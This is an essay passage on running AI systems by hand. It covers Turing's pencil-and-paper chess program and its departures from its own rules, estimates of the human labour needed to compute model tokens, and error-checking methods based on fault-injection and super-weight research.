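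Ordinary tests can also hide how often a model fails on questions it sometimes gets right. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. The gap of about eleven points comes from questions that the models answered correctly on some tries or in some versions but not in others, because a question that a model always gets wrong lowers both scores equally. Voting can correct these failures when the right answer is still the most common one. When a particular wording makes a wrong answer more common than the right one, repeating the same prompt will not help, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest rephrasing it between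 votes.

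## Running a stronger system by hand: Turing's chess program and present AI models

The most direct test of the pencil-and-paper argument is for people to work by hand through the program of a system that outperforms them. The one well-documented early attempt used a weak chess program, so it tested whether a person can follow a long program exactly, but not whether people can reproduce play better than their own.

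### Turing plays as the machine

In 1948 Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne wrote the rules of a chess program, later known as Turochamp, before any machine could run it. Turing ran it himself with pencil and paper. In 1952 he used it to play a recorded game in Manchester against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and lost in 29 moves.

*Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes the rules of Turing's chess program and what happened when programmers finally ran them. For each possible move, Turing had to consider the replies, follow captures until none were left, and score the resulting positions. A pawn counted 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. Other factors, such as how many squares a piece could reach, changed the score by smaller amounts. The article gives his time per move as more than half an hour in one place and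 as fifteen to twenty minutes in another.

In 2004 Mathias Feist of the software company ChessBase wrote a working version of Turing's chess program. In many positions from the Glennie game, it chose a different move from Turing's. The article gives the total as ten, but its annotated record of the game marks eleven. Its text also describes one at move four that the record leaves out.

Turing departed from his rules on the first move. He moved the pawn in front of his king two squares, although the rules favour moving it one. A pawn earns 0.2 points for each square it advances, so the longer move earns 0.2 more than the shorter one. But the rules also penalise an exposed king. The player imagines a queen on the king's square, counts the squares it could move to, and subtracts the square root of that number. The longer move opens two squares and loses 1.4 points, while the shorter opens one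 and loses 1. Overall, the shorter move scores 4.4 and the longer 4.2. Turing correctly gave his own move 4.2, but he wrongly added an asterisk, which meant that every other move scored lower.

Feist thinks that Turing never calculated the shorter move. A chess player knows that the king is in no danger at the start, so Turing probably took off 0.2 points for the shorter advance and dismissed it. Friedel and Kasparov liken his shortcuts to alpha-beta pruning, a later technique, which skips only moves that cannot affect the choice. But this shortcut changed the choice. Someone who knew no chess would have had no reason to skip the calculation. Lardner likewise reported that de Prony's most accurate human computers knew only how to add and subtract.

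Other departures happened because Turing did not follow some captures to the end. On move five he put a bishop on a square where a series of exchanges would lose him a pawn. If he had put it where Feist's version did, the same exchanges would have ended with the bishop taking Black's queen.

Turing's last departure from the program, at move 29, lost the game. Kasparov, the former world champion, said in a 2012 lecture that "the machine blundered a queen" by taking a pawn on that move. Feist's reconstruction of the program moves a rook instead, so if the reconstruction is right, the blunder was Turing's.

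### Slips, shortcuts or missing rules

Friedel suggested that Turing grew tired after about fifteen moves. Two of the eleven marked departures fall in the first fourteen moves and the other nine in the last fifteen. But the positions had also become more complicated, with more captures to follow, so tiredness may not be the whole explanation. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told Friedel to look for the fault in Turing, who "did not care about details".

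Friedel and Kasparov also quote Champernowne, who suspected that "we were a bit slapdash" and had made a number of slips because the arithmetic was so tedious. They apply his remark to the 1952 game against Glennie. But Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing (1953), *Chess*, prints more of the letter, which shows that Champernowne was recalling a 1948 trial in which the system beat his wife, a beginner. His remark is good evidence that people make slips when they carry out such rules by hand, but it isn't evidence about the Glennie game.

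The reconstruction could also be wrong. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own program from Turing's rules, and it reproduced most of the departures. *Engine descriptions* reports that another reconstruction, PyTuroChamp, also favours the one-square pawn move and plays Turing's move only with an extra setting that rewards advancing. However, all three rely on the same written rules, so if Turing used a rule that he never wrote down, they would all be wrong in the same way. This is unlikely for the first move, since his score for the move he played agrees with theirs, but it could explain some of the later departures.

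The record of the game is not fully reliable either. Turing's typescript has a different move 21 from the published versions, followed by a line of play that includes an illegal move and a checkmate that makes no sense. On two other moves, Turing chose the same move as Feist's version but scored it differently. An error in the score did not change the choice there, because the best move still ranked first.

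Turing departed from his program in 11 of 29 moves. That is a poor result, but it doesn't give his error rate per step, because each move required many calculations and he apparently skipped some on purpose. He also had nobody to check his work by repeating it. A modern computer scores all the legal moves in a position in under five milliseconds, so it can check the whole game in less than a second.

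### One token by hand

Turing argued that a chess program could outplay its programmer, because a machine's speed might let it carry the analysis further than a person could in the same time. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million possible moves a second, according to Copeland's introduction. A person who spent one minute on each move would need about 380 years, without rest, to match one second of its work.

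Language models are a simpler case because nearly all the work is one operation, multiplying numbers and adding up the products. A model's parameters, or weights, are fixed numbers set during training. To produce a token, someone would start with a list of numbers representing the text so far, multiply them by weights, add up the products to get a new list, and repeat this through many layers. The last list has a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the person can write the token with the highest score.

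GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019, has about 124 million weights. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Multiplying two three-digit numbers and adding the product to a running total might take a person 30 seconds, so one person working without rest would need about 118 years per token. A staff of 450, the size of the Mathematical Tables Project at its peak, would need a little over a year if each person worked 2,000 hours a year.

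This leaves out some work. The procedure needs tens of thousands of values of functions such as the exponential, which the staff could look up in printed tables. Each hundred tokens of earlier text adds about 1.8 million steps, if the staff have kept their intermediate results. They would also have to process the question before starting on the answer, and each token of the question would take about two-thirds as much work as a token of the answer.

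GPT-2 small is not a stronger mind than a person, so the estimate needs scaling up. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time. It has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion per token, because it selects 16 of 896 groups of weights, called experts. A smaller model, K2-Horizon 375B-A23B, uses about 23 billion per token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranks it first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent tests.

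| | GPT-2 small | K2-Horizon | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per token | 124 million | 23 billion | 104 billion |
| One person without rest | 118 years | 22,000 years | 99,000 years |
| 450 full-time workers | 1.1 years | 210 years | 960 years |
| Slips at 1 in 10,000 steps | 12,400 | 2.3 million | 10.4 million |
| Voters per step for under a 1% chance of any error | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The last row assumes that slips are independent, that the voting itself is free of errors, and that voters who slip together all write the same wrong number. The values in that row barely change between models that differ more than 800-fold in size. Correcting the slips multiplies the labour by five or seven, while moving from GPT-2 small to Kimi K3 multiplies it by 840.

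A million full-time workers could compute one token of Kimi K3's output by hand in about five months, or in three years if every step were done seven times, by different people. At the slower rate, an answer of a thousand tokens would take 3,000 years. Hiring more people would eventually stop helping, because the model has 93 layers and each depends on the results of the one before.

### Which slips matter

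The table counts every slip as a failure, but a slip is less likely to change a language model's output than a decimal of pi. Each new number in the model is the sum of hundreds or thousands of products, so a small mistake in one product hardly changes the total. The final choice depends only on which token scores highest. If the best scores 12.3 and the next best 11.8, an error of 0.1 in either score doesn't change the choice.

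Research on computer hardware gives some idea of how well AI models tolerate errors. A stray particle or a worn component can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models working on thirteen sets of problems. Even in the worst conditions, average accuracy fell by only about four percentage points on multiple-choice questions and five on mathematics and programming.

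The effect of a flipped bit depended heavily on its position. The models stored each number in 16 bits, some for its digits and five for its exponent, which sets the number's size much as the position of a decimal point does. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 32,768. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84 per cent without faults and 63 per cent when the highest exponent bit flipped. It stayed above 80 per cent when the flip was in any other position.

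Flipping one of the lower exponent bits multiplies or divides a number by 2, 4, 16 or 256. Judging by these results, a clerk who misplaced a single decimal point by one place would usually do little harm, but misplacing it by five places could ruin the answer.

Models also tolerate coarse rounding. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues rounded the numbers in one kind of multiplication in Phi to 8-bit integers, which allow only about 255 different values. Accuracy fell by about one point on each of two sets of questions. Rounding like this would also help people computing by hand. They could work out the sign separately and look up every product in a printed table of about 16,000 entries instead of multiplying.

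But these experiments introduced only one fault at a time, and a hand run of GPT-2 small would contain thousands. A rough calculation suggests how much the small faults would matter. Suppose each number is a sum of 768 products of similar size, with random signs. The total is then typically about √768, or 28, times the size of one product. If one product in 10,000 is wrong by about its own size, the typical error in a total is √(768/10,000), or 0.28, times the size of one product. This is 1 per cent of the total, roughly comparable to the effect of 8-bit rounding.

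One product a thousand times too large would swamp the sum it belongs to. If one slip in a hundred were of that kind, the calculation for each token of GPT-2 small would contain 124 of them. The staff would therefore have to catch gross errors but could leave many of the small ones. Differencing, a check that human computers used, suits this need because it exposes large errors. It misses errors in the last digit, which was a weakness for a table of logarithms but would matter much less here.

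Slips matter more at some points than at others. Accuracy suffered more from faults in Phi's last few layers, where fewer later steps could dilute them. In one mathematics problem, faults at most steps of the answer did almost no harm, but faults at two steps cut accuracy by up to 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues think such steps may be the ones that write the numbers used in the reasoning, rather than words like "the". In models like Kimi K3, choosing the wrong experts can also do severe damage. The steps that make this choice use less than 0.1 per cent of the weights, so an office could repeat them many times with little extra work.

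Even a harmless error can change the wording when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If a slip replaces "big" with "large", the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer may differ. People would have to remove almost every slip to get the exact text, but could tolerate more if they only wanted an answer of the same quality.

### A single weight that can ruin a model

A few weights matter far more than the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write, as it does in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, removing thousands of that model's other unusually large weights, including some larger than the critical one, does only slight damage.

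*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on more models. Setting between one and six critical weights to zero badly damaged all five models for which earlier work had located such weights. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B cut its score on four-choice science questions from 80 per cent to 26 per cent, where guessing gives about 25 per cent.

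In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the layers where critical weights usually occur, and measured no effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because the earlier work had found them by looking for weights that produce abnormally large intermediate results, and these need not be the largest weights.

These experiments removed the weight altogether. A copyist who wrote 1.43 for 1.42 would do far less damage than one who left the number out. Critical weights are also easy to find, because the abnormally large results show up the first time anyone runs the model. The staff could then check these few weights as often as they liked.

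But a critical weight makes it dangerous to cross out every result far outside the usual range on the assumption that somebody has misplaced a decimal point, because the model depends on some of those large numbers. The staff should instead repeat any calculation that gives an unusual number, and keep the number if another method gives the same result.

### When every worker has the same wrong sheet

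Voting cannot correct a wrong number in the program, because every voter reads the same number. At 500 weights to a page, GPT-2 small would fill about 250,000 pages, and Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 billion. If copyists made errors as often as Babbage's printers did, about once in 5,800 entries, the paper copy of GPT-2 small would contain about 21,000 wrong weights.

A wrong weight also affects every token, whereas a slip in arithmetic has no lasting effect unless it changes something that later steps use. On a programming test, the three models that Huang and colleagues studied averaged 42.4 per cent without faults, 40.2 per cent with a temporary fault while they processed the question, and 38.2 per cent with a damaged weight.

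Two groups can catch copying errors by copying the weights separately, comparing their copies, and checking both against totals calculated from the original. Totals calculated from a faulty copy would match that copy, so they would not reveal its errors.

The same totals can check the arithmetic. Suppose that the inputs are 2 and 3, and that the weights for two outputs are:

| Input | Weight for first output | Weight for second output | Total of weights |
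|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14, which add up to 31. Multiplying the inputs by the totals and adding the results should give the same number, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is 31. If somebody had written 71 for 17, the outputs would add up to 85.

In GPT-2 small, a block with 768 inputs and 768 outputs takes about 590,000 steps to compute and about 1,500 to check this way. At one slip in 10,000 steps, the block would contain about 59 slips and would nearly always fail the check. If two people did each step and repeated it whenever they disagreed, at most about one error would remain in the computation of a whole token, and the totals would almost certainly expose it. This would slightly more than double the work, whereas a vote of five would multiply it by five. The totals can also expose a mistake that both people made,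 because the check uses different numbers.

Computer engineers use similar checks. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking only the most vulnerable multiplications, about 31 per cent of the total, would prevent 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss caused by faults.

### Different readings and damaged notes

Workers may also interpret the same rules differently. Turing wrote that a computer can do any calculation that someone can explain "quite unambiguously in English", but his chess rules left room for doubt. His co-author, Champernowne, recalled that a bishop and a knight had equal value and that each extra square a piece could reach counted equally, whereas Turing's published rules give the bishop half a point more and use square roots to score mobility. Champernowne admitted that his memory was weak, and he was describing the 1948 version.

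If a calculation took centuries, each generation would learn the rules from the one before, and a small change of meaning could become the standard reading, leaving everyone in agreement on the wrong result. The best protection is to keep worked examples with the rules and require everyone to reproduce them before starting. If Turing had left the full calculation for a few of his moves, Feist could have seen exactly where his program's calculations differed from Turing's. Examples cannot cover every case, but a language model is easier to specify than a chess player's judgement. It repeats a few kinds of operation billions of times, so a short set of examples can cover each kind, including how to round.

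Intermediate results need protection too, because the staff reuse their notes on earlier tokens when computing every later token. Models tolerate damage to these notes fairly well on average. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits in them, accuracy on science questions fell by less than one point. But the effect depended on the layer. Phi scored 82.5 per cent with faults in the notes for one layer and 73.3 per cent with faults in the notes for the next.

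Huang and colleagues also tried calculating the first token of an answer twice and starting again if the two results differed. This caught 82 per cent of harmful faults and delayed the first token by about 3 per cent. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the notes that both calculations used, so both gave the same wrong token.

*ReaLM* (2025) notes that error-correcting codes deal effectively with memory faults in computers, and a simple code works on paper. A clerk arranges a hundred digits in ten rows of ten, adds up each row and column, and writes the last digit of each sum at the end of its row or column. If damp later turns a 3 into an 8, one row and one column will each add up to 5 too much, and the clerk can correct the digit where they cross by subtracting 5. The code can fail when two digits are wrong. If damp turned two 3s in the same row into 8s, the row's sum would rise by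 10 and its last digit would stay the same. The clerk could tell from the columns that something was wrong, but not in which row, so the office should keep a second copy in another building.

### Having no correct answer to compare with

Ferguson could check his value of pi against a second formula, and Feist can now check Turing's moves against a program. People working through a stronger system's program by hand might have neither check. If the result surprised them, they could not tell from the result alone whether it was right for reasons they had missed or wrong because someone had made an arithmetic mistake. Glennie might reasonably have taken the loss of the queen for a weakness in the program.

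However, the staff can check that they followed the program without knowing the right answer. They can compare the totals in the example above without knowing what the numbers mean. Two groups can also run the program separately and compare their results after every layer, which locates a disagreement long before the final token. Before starting, the staff can practise on a question for which they still have the machine's intermediate results.

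None of this can show that the system's answer is true, because a faithful copy of its calculation includes its mistakes. If the answer is a formal proof, the staff can check the proof separately, and if it passes, any slips made in producing it don't matter. If the answer is a chess move or a piece of advice, they may be able to confirm only that the program gives that answer.
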